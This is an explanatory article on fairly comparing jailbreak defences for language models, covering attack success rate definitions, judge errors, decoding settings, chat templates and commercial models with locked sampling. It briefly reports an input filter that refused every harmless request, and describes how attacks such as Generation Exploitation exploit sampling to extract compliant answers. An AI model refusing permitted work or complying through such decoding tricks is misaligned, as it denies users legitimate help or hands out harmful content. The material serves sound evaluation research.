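# Fair comparison of jailbreak defences: decoding settings, response generation and attribution of gains

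## What a comparison of jailbreak defences measures

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building weapons. A jailbreak is an input written to get the model to answer such a request anyway. A jailbreak defence is any change a developer makes so that jailbreaks succeed less often. The change can be to the model, its input, its output or its decoding, which is the procedure that turns the model's token probabilities into text.

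Researchers usually compare defences by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an evaluation records a success for the attacker. A typical paper reports one rate for the model without the defence (the undefended baseline) and a lower rate for the model with it, and credits the gap to the defence. But each rate also depends on the evaluation protocol, which includes the prompts, the sampling method, the maximum response length, the number of attempts allowed and who scores the results. If the protocol differs between the two measurements, the gap also includes the effect of that difference.

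### Where defences act

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sort defences into six stages, from training the model to the last check on its answer. A training defence changes the model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts paired with refusals. An input filter blocks suspicious user messages before they reach the model. The perplexity filter, a simple example, measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so it tends to catch prompts containing machine-made gibberish. Input modification lets the message through but changes it or adds to it. A self-reminder, for example, adds an instruction to answer responsibly.

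The other three stages come later. A decoding defence such as SafeDecoding adjusts token probabilities while the model is generating. Output revision passes the finished answer to a second model, such as Aligner, which can rewrite it. An output filter either leaves the answer alone or blocks it. For example, Llama Guard classifies the request and the answer together, and the system replaces an answer that falls into a hazard category with a stock refusal.

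The categories are not firm, and papers place SmoothLLM in three different ones. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on them and aggregates the results. Luo and Han classify it as input modification. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), put it among the filters that act after generation, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) groups it with decoding-time methods. The label matters little, but the mechanism raises the practical question of whether the several model calls behind one answer count as one attempt or several.

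The usual solution is to treat the model and its defence as a single unit, the defended system, which takes a user's message and returns a final text. Each final text counts as one attempt, whatever the system did to produce it. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, builds something close to this into its software, where every defence is a module that transforms the model's input or output, and users can chain modules. Defences that alter the weights or the decoding do not fit that interface, but they can still be treated as part of a defended system.

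### From a harmful request to a score

An evaluation begins with a list of harmful requests. Luo and Han, for example, use the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, a public dataset. An attack then turns each request into one or more attack prompts. Static attacks reuse prompts prepared without considering the defence, while adaptive attacks fit their prompts to the defended system. Luo and Han chose their attacks by testing them on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.

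Next, software places the prompt in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates system, user and assistant text in the model's input. It may also add a system prompt at this step. Meta originally recommended a safety prompt for its open model Llama 2 but later withdrew the recommendation, so Luo and Han leave the prompt out. An evaluation that includes it tests a different system, even though the model name is the same.

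The defended system then generates a response. Luo and Han set the temperature, which controls how often less probable tokens appear, to 1 and cap most models at 2,048 new tokens. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. Xu and colleagues say the judge should compare the response with the original harmful request, because the attack prompt may look nothing like it. However, their formula for ASR gives the judge the attack prompt instead. This is probably a notation error, but an evaluator who followed the formula literally would run a different test.

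The last step combines the labels into one number, and there is more than one way to do it.

### Three attack success rates

Let $D$ be the set of harmful requests, and let $I_{d,n}$ equal 1 if the judge records a success on attempt $n$ for request $d$, and 0 otherwise. The first version of ASR averages over all attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} I_{d,n}$$

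The second counts a request as broken if any of its $N$ attempts succeeds:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{n} I_{d,n}$$

The third does the same over $V$ variants of an attack, such as the same request in several languages, instead of over repeated attempts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{ens}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{v} I_{d,v}$$

Suppose an evaluator sends five requests three times each and gets these results, where 1 is a success for the attacker.

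| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 15 attempts succeeded, so the average rate is 33%. At least one attempt succeeded for three of the five requests, so the any-of-three rate is 60%. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt at each request would have reported 20%.

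Now suppose that the three columns came from three attack variants with one attempt each. The ensemble rate is again 60%, but it now describes an attacker who has three different prompts rather than one who sends the same prompt three times. Computing a rate for each variant separately and reporting the highest gives 40%. Both the ensemble rate and the highest single-variant rate have been called "Top-1" in the literature.

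Luo and Han address this by fixing the total number of queries per request and counting an attack as successful if any query succeeds. With a budget of 36 queries, an attack with three variants gets 12 tries per variant and an attack with nine variants gets four. This makes the attacks comparable, though the success rate is meaningful only alongside the query budget.

The names of improvement measures are ambiguous too. Xu and colleagues define "defense success rate" as the relative reduction in ASR, $(\alpha-\alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) uses the same term for the share of jailbreak prompts that a guardrail stops, which involves no baseline. If 10% of attacks succeed without a defence and 5% succeed with it, the relative reduction is 50%, while the share of attacks that fail is 95%.

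### What an observed difference contains

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that an ASR depends on the judge, the attack settings and the model configuration together. Suppose a paper reports 40% for the undefended model under protocol A and 20% for the defended model under protocol B, perhaps because the researchers copied the first number from an earlier publication and measured only the second themselves. If the undefended model scores 24% under protocol B, the change of protocol accounts for 16 points of the apparent 20-point drop and the defence for only 4.

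| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 40% | 24% |
| Defended model | not measured | 20% |

The apparent gain of 20 points now splits into two parts:

$$40-20=(40-24)+(24-20)=16+4$$

Changing the protocol alone lowered the undefended model's score by 16 points. Under B, the defence lowered it by only 4 more points, a relative reduction of 17% rather than the 50% obtained by crediting the defence with both drops.

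It would be wrong to conclude that the defence is worth 4 points in general, because the empty cell could hold almost anything. If the defended model scored 36% under A, the defence would be worth 4 points under either protocol. If it scored 22% under A, the defence would be worth 18 points there and 4 under B. The difference between those two effects is the interaction between defence and protocol. Write $u$ and $d$ for the true rates of the undefended and defended systems, with the protocol as a subscript. The observed difference, with hats for measured rates, is then

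$$\hat u_A-\hat d_B=\underbrace{(u_A-d_A)}_{\text{defence, under A}}+\underbrace{(u_A-u_B)}_{\text{protocol}}-\underbrace{\big[(u_A-d_A)-(u_B-d_B)\big]}_{\text{interaction}}+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is chance. With 22% in the empty cell and chance set aside, this reads $18+16-14=20$.

Such interactions are not unusual. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to several undefended models and counted a request as a success if any query succeeded. Increasing the budget from 5 to 80 queries per request raised the success rate from 58% to 98% for Vicuna, an older open model with weak safeguards, but only from 4% to 9% for Llama 2. This compares two models rather than one model with and without a defence, but there is no reason to expect a defended model to respond to a larger budget exactly as its undefended baseline does.

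The remaining difference may be due to chance. On 100 requests, the 4 points in the example amount to four requests. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the underlying rate, and they cite published evaluations with as few as 40 requests.

A low rate for a defended system can therefore mean very little without the undefended rate under the same protocol. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey that covers jailbreaks of AI agents, includes this rate in one table. SafeDecoding's low ASR of 4.50% is still higher than the 2.51% for the model with no defence, and Aligner's 23.81% is far higher. Self-Reminder's 2.01% is slightly below the baseline, a 20% reduction by Xu and colleagues' formula but a difference of only half a percentage point. Prompt Guard, an input filter,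 reaches 0% but has an over-refusal rate of 100%, meaning that it refused all the harmless requests too.

### Different questions and bad measurements

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish two ways in which a comparison of success rates can fail. The comparison lacks what they call conceptual coherence if the two rates measure different quantities. It lacks measurement validity if the rates are meant to measure the same quantity but measure it badly.

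They explain conceptual coherence with a clinical trial. Suppose researchers compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Nobody would accept this as evidence for the new treatment. Enrolling more patients would not help, because it would only make the estimates of two incomparable quantities more precise.

Chouldechova and colleagues find the same mistake in a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, which samples responses under many decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, which searches for an effective prompt by optimisation. They generated one response per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation they generated 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the one that went to the judge. If a request has a 1%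 chance of success on each independent response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The 89% therefore roughly measures how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% measures how often a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its own search succeeded.

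That case concerns attacks, but a defence paper makes the same error if it compares a baseline's any-of-ten rate with the defended system's single-attempt rate. A better judge cannot fix this. The evaluator needs responses from both systems that can be scored under the same definition of success.

The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten "harmful" requests about political activity from a published dataset and checked them against the OpenAI policy the requests were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Answering those two raises a model's ASR even though the policy permits it.

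Judges are the other weak point. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, attacks in low-resource languages had a mean ASR of 96.0% according to a keyword rule and 2.7% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. A judge that is merely too strict or too lenient on everything is not the worst case, though. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it labels as successes by mistake. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

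$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, and the whole 14-point gap comes from the judge's errors. Its TPR and FPR must be 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

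This limits what even a matched comparison can establish, including the 4-point difference under protocol B. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the expected difference is the true difference multiplied by $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a real improvement of 10 points would show up as 6, which is too small but in the right direction. If the error rates differ between the systems, the judge can produce a gap where none exists or reverse the sign of a real one. A defence that rewrites answers or cuts them short changes the kind of text the judge labels, so it isn't safe to assume equal error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each system.

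## Decoding settings: temperature, sampling and seeds

Decoding settings are among the easiest parts of a protocol to mismatch, because a results table doesn't show that one system ran at a temperature of 1 and the other at 0.7. A calculation for a single refusal shows how much this mismatch can matter.

### From scores to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities, and the temperature $T$ divides each score first:

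$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between token scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability, and raising it narrows them. The formula is undefined at $T=0$, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

Top-k and top-p sampling limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling ranks tokens by probability and keeps the smallest top-ranked group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases, the software then rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have recently appeared. In its usual form, it divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it, so a penalty of 1.1 lowers a score of 5 to about 4.5. The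 seed is the starting value of the random number generator used to draw tokens.

A full record of decoding settings therefore includes more than the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at temperature 0.8 with top-k 40, top-p 0.9, a repetition penalty of 1.1 over the last 64 tokens, and seed 0. They ran Qwen3 at temperature 0.6 with top-k 20 and no repetition penalty. Qwen3's ASR and Llama 2's were therefore measured under different decoding settings, which is one reason they decline to explain why one model scored higher than another.

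Suppose a model is about to write the first token of its answer to a harmful request and has only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply. If the refusal token scores 2 units higher, the probability of compliance at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{2/T})$.

| Setting | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
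| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.90 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 100% | 0% |

A top-p of 0.85 removes compliance because the refusal token's 88.1% probability already exceeds the threshold. At 0.90 the refusal token falls short of the threshold, so compliance keeps its 11.9% probability.

If an evaluator runs the undefended model at temperature 1 and the defended system at 0.5, the rate on requests like this one falls from 11.9% to 1.8% even if the defence does nothing. A paper could report this as an 85% relative reduction.

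Two programs with the same decoding settings may still behave differently if they apply those settings in a different order. For example, with temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.95, software that applies temperature first raises the refusal token's probability from 88.1% to 98.2%. This exceeds the top-p threshold, so the compliance token is removed. Software that applies top-p first keeps both tokens, because 88.1% is below the threshold, and applying temperature then leaves a 1.8% chance of compliance.

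A real model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, and early tokens strongly influence the rest of the response, though the first one does not settle all of it. *Leak@k* (2025), a study of unlearning (training a model to forget particular information), includes a case where sampling one sensitive token made the model assign much higher probability to the sensitive tokens that came next. Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, had already used the effect of decoding on safety in its Generation Exploitation attack.

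A comparison of two sampled systems needs several seeds for each, because using the same seed for both does not remove the effect of chance. The generator produces the same random numbers, but the defence changes the token probabilities, so the same number can select a different token. Once the two responses differ by one token, the model is also continuing two different texts. A recorded seed still helps someone rerun one system.

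### How often the same request gets a different label

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how much these draws change the outcome. In the revised version of October 2026, Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from the public datasets AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. The requests contained no jailbreaks, and Larsen switched off top-k and top-p so that temperature and seed were the only decoding settings that varied.

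A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A request "flips" if its responses do not all get the same label. The table gives the share of requests that flipped across the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
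| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average flip rate over the four models rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The flips at temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, come from numerical variation in the computation and inconsistency in the judge.

These figures overstate the instability of a typical ASR, because many flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses per request, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% with partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% with partial answers counted as refusals. Flips in opposite directions also cancel in an average, so a fifth of requests can flip while the overall rate barely changes.

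The mix of requests also matters a lot, because a dataset full of copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, will make any system look erratic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

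Most evaluations take one response per request, so Larsen also checked how often a single response got the same label as the majority across the five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Agreement with the majority of all 20 responses, pooled across temperatures, was 92.5%.

These percentages somewhat overstate agreement, because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority. If a fair coin toss decided which of two labels each response received, one response would still match the majority of its own group of five about 69% of the time. The 98.7% measures how well greedy runs agree with each other, not how well they agree with the model's behaviour at temperature 1.

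Compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, although the two-token example would lead us to expect it to rise with temperature. Larsen suggests that sampling at this temperature may produce less coherent text that doesn't really engage with the request, which would lower the score without making the model safer.

Another explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. Suppose a model firmly refuses most requests and readily answers the few others. On a request where compliance leads by 2 units, greedy decoding complies every time and sampling at temperature 1 complies 88.1% of the time. A higher temperature turns almost none of the firm refusals into compliance, so the overall compliance rate can fall. Both effects may have contributed to Larsen's results. Either way, an evaluator cannot assume that testing the defended system at a higher temperature than its baseline is the cautious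 choice, since the higher temperature might itself lower the score.

### Whether papers need to report the temperature

Some researchers think the target model's temperature matters too little to report. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were Best-of-N, which tries many altered copies of a request, and PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which use a language model to develop the prompts or the conversation. They ran each attack with five seeds, then regenerated the target's responses at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. Two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard served as judges.

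Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the ASR by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and did not change the ranking of attack configurations. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the temperature at this stage "need not be reported".

This advice is hard to accept because it doesn't follow from either of the prompt-set sizes they report. Their discussion mentions a set of ten prompts, on which a single changed outcome is worth 10 points. With five attack seeds, that makes 50 results per rate. Even if all 50 were independent, a rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of about 14 points in each direction, so the study could easily miss a consistent effect of several points. In an appendix, however, they calculate confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and 5,000 results, which is hard to reconcile with using a subset of JailbreakBench, whose list of harmful behaviours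 has only 100 entries. If 5,000 is right anyway, the margin is below 2 points and an 18-point change is far too large to be chance.

It also conflicts with an earlier passage in the same paper, where they call ASR sensitive to temperature and give the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1. They add that nobody can compare results from papers that neither fix nor report the temperature. Their closing checklist takes a middle position, listing temperature reporting as good practice but secondary.

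The advice makes more sense for their question of whether one attack ranks above another. An error of 18 points can leave a ranking unchanged if the attacks are far enough apart. But a defence paper reports the size of a drop, and 18 points is larger than many of those drops. The error also has no steady direction, so a reader who doesn't know the temperatures cannot tell whether to adjust the drop upwards or downwards.

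*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) provides a direct counterexample. The ASR of an attack called LAA on the model in its ordinary state rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. The difference is again 18 points, but here it makes the attack ten times as successful. The original evaluations of attacks span this same range, with temperature 1 for LAA, 0.7 for AutoDAN (which evolves prompts by genetic search) and 0 for PAIR.

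The same experiments compared the model in several "states", such as playing a persona. Under LAA, the gaps between the states' ASRs were largest at temperature 0 and shrank as the temperature rose, whereas under AutoDAN they started small and grew. A defended system and its undefended baseline are also two versions of one model, so the gap between their ASRs may well depend on temperature too.

The two-token example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, without a defence, compliance leads by 2 units on eight of ten requests. The defence reverses six of those, so refusal now leads by 2 units on eight requests and compliance by 2 units on the other two.

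| | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 80% | 72.8% |
| Defended system | 20% | 27.2% |
| Difference | 60 points | 45.7 points |

Raising the temperature lowers one rate and raises the other. The measured gain differs by 14 points between the two columns, even though the defence is the same and both comparisons are properly matched. Readers therefore need to know the temperature at which a paper measured its gain.

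### The dispute over greedy decoding

Many researchers avoid choosing sampling settings by using greedy decoding throughout. Beyer and colleagues call it the dominant setup in research on robustness to jailbreaks, and according to *Leak@k* most evaluations of unlearning also rely on it. Greedy decoding is attractive because it needs only one response per request. Comparing two systems on 100 requests takes 200 responses, rather than the 1,000 needed with five samples per request. Another group using the same model and software should also get nearly the same result.

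Greedy decoding repeats labels more reliably than text. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests at temperature 0, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Greedy decoding is still much more repeatable than sampling, and few settings are better for a quick check during development.

Beyer and colleagues object that greedy decoding doesn't match how people use chatbots, which normally sample their answers. In the first example above, where refusal leads by 2 units, the model refuses under greedy decoding and is recorded as safe. But if 1,000 users send the request to a deployed model that samples at temperature 1, about 119 get an answer that starts to comply. Beyer and colleagues also argue that an evaluator can reduce noise by drawing more samples, while repeating a greedy run gives almost no new information. They prefer that evaluators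 draw several responses under realistic settings and judge each one separately.

Scholten and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that deterministic evaluations falsely indicated successful unlearning and alignment. They propose replacing the single greedy result with measures of the model's whole output distribution that come with high-probability guarantees. *Leak@k* makes the fair objection that these measures work at the level of tokens and do not check whether a sampled answer conveys the forgotten information. This objection affects how to measure the problem but does not weaken the case against relying on greedy decoding alone.

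Both groups worry that greedy decoding makes a single system look too safe. In a comparison of two systems, it can either understate or overstate the effect of a defence. Suppose a defence widens refusal's lead over compliance from 2 units to 4. At temperature 1, compliance falls from 11.9% to 1.8%, but under greedy decoding it is 0% both before and after, so the defence appears to have no effect. Now suppose compliance leads by 0.1 units without the defence and refusal leads by 0.1 with it. Compliance on that request falls from 100% to 0% under greedy decoding, but only from 52.5% to 47.5% at temperature 1, a change hardly anyone would notice in use.

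Sampling can also mislead if a defence simply makes the model more predictable. Scholten and colleagues' remedy for leaks in unlearned models includes a training objective based on entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). *Leak@k* criticises this kind of remedy for reducing the variety of the model's output. A jailbreak defence could have a similar effect by accident. If fine-tuning doubled every score, running the defended model at temperature 1 would be identical to running the original at temperature 0.5. The model would give fewer harmful answers to requests it already tended to refuse. This gain would be real, but lowering the original model's temperature would achieve it without the defence. Testing the undefended model at a few lower temperatures would show whether this had happened.

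Separating two requirements resolves much of the dispute. Both systems need to use the same decoding settings, or nobody can credit the difference in results to the defence. Those settings also need to resemble what users will get, or the difference may have little to do with real use. Greedy decoding on both sides meets the first requirement, but it is unrealistic for a product that samples at temperature 1. Comparing a defended system at the product's settings with a greedy baseline from an older paper is realistic on only one side, and the two systems no longer share the same settings.

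Researchers can satisfy both requirements by sampling both systems at the deployment settings for the main result and adding a greedy run of each as a control. With five samples and one greedy response per request from each system, 100 requests produce 1,200 responses. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that deterministic decoding can serve as a control but shouldn't be the only test when people normally run the model with sampling. If the rate of harmful answers doesn't change under greedy decoding but clearly drops under sampling, this suggests that the defence suppresses occasional harmful answers to requests the model already tended to refuse.

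If nobody has deployed the system yet, there is no single realistic setting to copy, but the model developer's recommended settings are a reasonable substitute. Testing at a second temperature is worth the extra work if users will be able to change the temperature.

### When the defence changes the decoding

Some defences work by changing the decoding, which seems to rule out keeping it fixed in a comparison. *SafeDecoding* (2024) is the standard example. For the first few tokens of the answer, it shifts the model's probabilities towards those of an expert, a second version of the model fine-tuned for safety. This makes the opening of a refusal more likely. After that, the model continues as usual.

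What has to stay fixed is the underlying sampler, meaning the temperature, top-k, top-p and repetition penalty. The model computes its probabilities, the defence modifies them, and the same sampler that the undefended model uses then picks a token. A simplified version of the shift mixes the model's probability $p_i$ with the expert's probability $e_i$:

$$q_i=(1-\alpha)\,p_i+\alpha\,e_i$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Suppose the model gives compliance 11.9%, the expert gives it 1.8%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The mixture gives it 6.9%, and the sampler then applies its temperature to the mixture.

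| Sampler | Undefended model | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Each row is a fair comparison. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right shows a drop of about 11 points, but temperature alone accounts for about 10 of them. A researcher can make this second comparison without noticing if the defence's published code sets a different temperature from the baseline script.

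Some defences may need a particular sampler or include a lower temperature in their design. It is then legitimate to compare the whole defence, including its decoding settings, with the model in its normal configuration. The evaluator should still run the undefended model with the new settings. If that run achieves most of the gain, a developer can get most of that benefit by changing the settings, without having to run an expert model.

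*SafeDecoding* reduced the ASR of GCG on Vicuna from 100% to 4%, and that of AutoDAN from 88% to 0%. No temperature effect measured so far comes near drops of that size. On Llama 2, which starts out much safer, PAIR fell from 18% to 4% and AutoDAN from 2% to 0%. Differences of 14 and 2 points are within the range that temperature alone has produced in other experiments, so the Llama 2 comparison depends much more on the defended and undefended models having used the same sampler.

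For other defences, the temperature is part of the claim. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method for keeping refusals stable when a model samples at high temperature, while preserving the variety that makes people choose a high temperature. We would learn almost nothing about such a method from greedy decoding, since the problem it addresses comes from sampling. The right test compares both systems at each of several temperatures. The usual benchmarks, such as JailbreakBench and the over-refusal test XSTest, leave this to the evaluator and do not prescribe a decoding procedure that keeps refusals stable as the temperature changes.

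### Commercial models with locked settings

All of this assumes that the evaluator can choose the decoding settings, which is true for open models but increasingly untrue for commercial ones.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* (as of November 2026), requests can include temperature and top-p only if the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so nobody outside OpenAI can set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it.

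Anthropic has also dropped these settings from some models. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's notes as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7 and warns that the model will ignore the values. A model that still accepts the settings may limit how users combine them. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, accepts temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*.

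Google's models differ in how they handle custom decoding settings. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the user fixes the seed, and changing another setting may still change the response. An example request in Google Cloud's documentation sets temperature, top-p, top-k and seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash. EvoLink (2026) reports that the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts custom values but ignores them without an error message. EvoLink sells access to models and its blog is not a strong source, but it cites Google's product page, which it says lists default values for the settings and states that custom values have no effect.

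Settings that a service ignores without returning an error are the dangerous ones, because a script can send temperature 0, get normal responses and log "temperature 0", and the paper will then report a greedy evaluation that never took place. The metadata that services publish is not reliable evidence that a setting takes effect. According to EvoLink, OpenRouter still listed temperature and seed as supported for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026.

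A simple way to test whether the temperature setting has any effect is to send some harmless open-ended prompts ten times each at both the lowest and highest temperatures and compare how much the answers vary. If they vary equally, the setting probably does nothing. The test needs both temperatures because some models give varying answers even at a genuine temperature of 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0, and the answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

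When a provider locks the decoding settings, an evaluator can still fairly compare defences that wrap around a model, such as filters and added instructions. The evaluator omits the sampling parameters from requests to both systems, uses the same model version and reasoning effort for both, and alternates between them so that any change by the provider affects them equally. The evaluator also needs to collect several responses to each request, because the randomness can't be switched off. The paper should state that the provider controlled the temperature and give the dates of the runs.

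This gives a shared setting that is also realistic, since ordinary users of the interface have no control over the temperature either. It rules out the greedy control. On GPT-6.1 Terra an evaluator could get the temperature setting back by turning reasoning off, but the default there is medium effort, and a model that doesn't reason may refuse differently. Such a run is useful as an extra condition and is a poor replacement for the main test. Even with an adjustable temperature, the provider's advice may point away from greedy decoding. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, quotes a note in Google's own interface that recommends the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may affect reasoning. (The user disagrees, at least for programming.)

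Defences that modify decoding cannot be applied to these models from outside the provider. SafeDecoding has to read and change the probability of each token, and OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities along with the temperature setting. Outside researchers can test such a defence only on open models, and only the provider can check whether its gain carries over to a commercial model.

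## Chat templates, system prompts, precision and serving software

Two laboratories can use identical decoding settings and still test different systems, because the model's input or numerical calculations may differ. Some of these differences have changed an ASR by about 30 points, while others barely affect it.

### From a message to tokens

A language model takes as input a list of numbers, each standing for a token. Software first wraps the user's message in the chat template, which ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A tokeniser then converts the full text, including the markup, into token numbers. Evaluators usually write only the message and leave the rest to a software library.

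The library may add a system prompt that the evaluator never wrote. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of reproducibility on maths and coding tests, includes its full prompts. The Qwen2.5 prompt contains the model's default system message, which gives its name and maker and calls it a helpful assistant. The prompts for two DeepSeek models have no system message and end with a marker that starts the model's reasoning. An evaluator who assembles the Qwen2.5 prompt by hand can easily leave out the default message, and the responses will probably look normal.

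The chat template in a developer's documentation may differ from the version in a popular library. Even a difference in white space matters, because many tokenisers encode a word differently when a space precedes it. Each marker in the template is normally a single special token, but if software treats it as ordinary text, the tokeniser splits it into several ordinary tokens and the boundary between turns is no longer clearly marked for the model.

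### One attack in six set-ups

Beyer and colleagues measured how much such details matter for one attack, GCG. They ran it for 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the first 100 requests in HarmBench. Their reference set-up used Meta's recommended chat template, included a system message, strictly filtered the tokens GCG could use, and stored the weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format.

| Change from the reference set-up | Many-trial ASR |
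|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, the official GCG code | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the attack | 73% |
| Weights in 8-bit integers (Int8) | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The evaluators judged a response at every step of the search, so these many-trial rates are any-of-N rates with about 250 attempts per request. They are not comparable with a rate for the final prompt alone.

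Beyer and colleagues regard every row as a best effort that a researcher might make. With a system message, the ASR still ranged from 71% to 85%. The rows for the token filter and the non-ASCII characters changed only which token sequences the attack could use, not the model. nanoGCG's filter lets through some sequences that no typed message could produce.

The smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper gives no intervals, and if the runs were independent, two rates near 77% on 100 requests would have to differ by about 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The cause of the 85% ASR is also unclear, because the table lists the strict filter for that row while the text describes nanoGCG's filter. Using 8-bit weights lowered the ASR by 6 points relative to the reference. The text reports a 14% lower ASR, but that figure compares the 8-bit model with the 85% row, which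 also used a different template.

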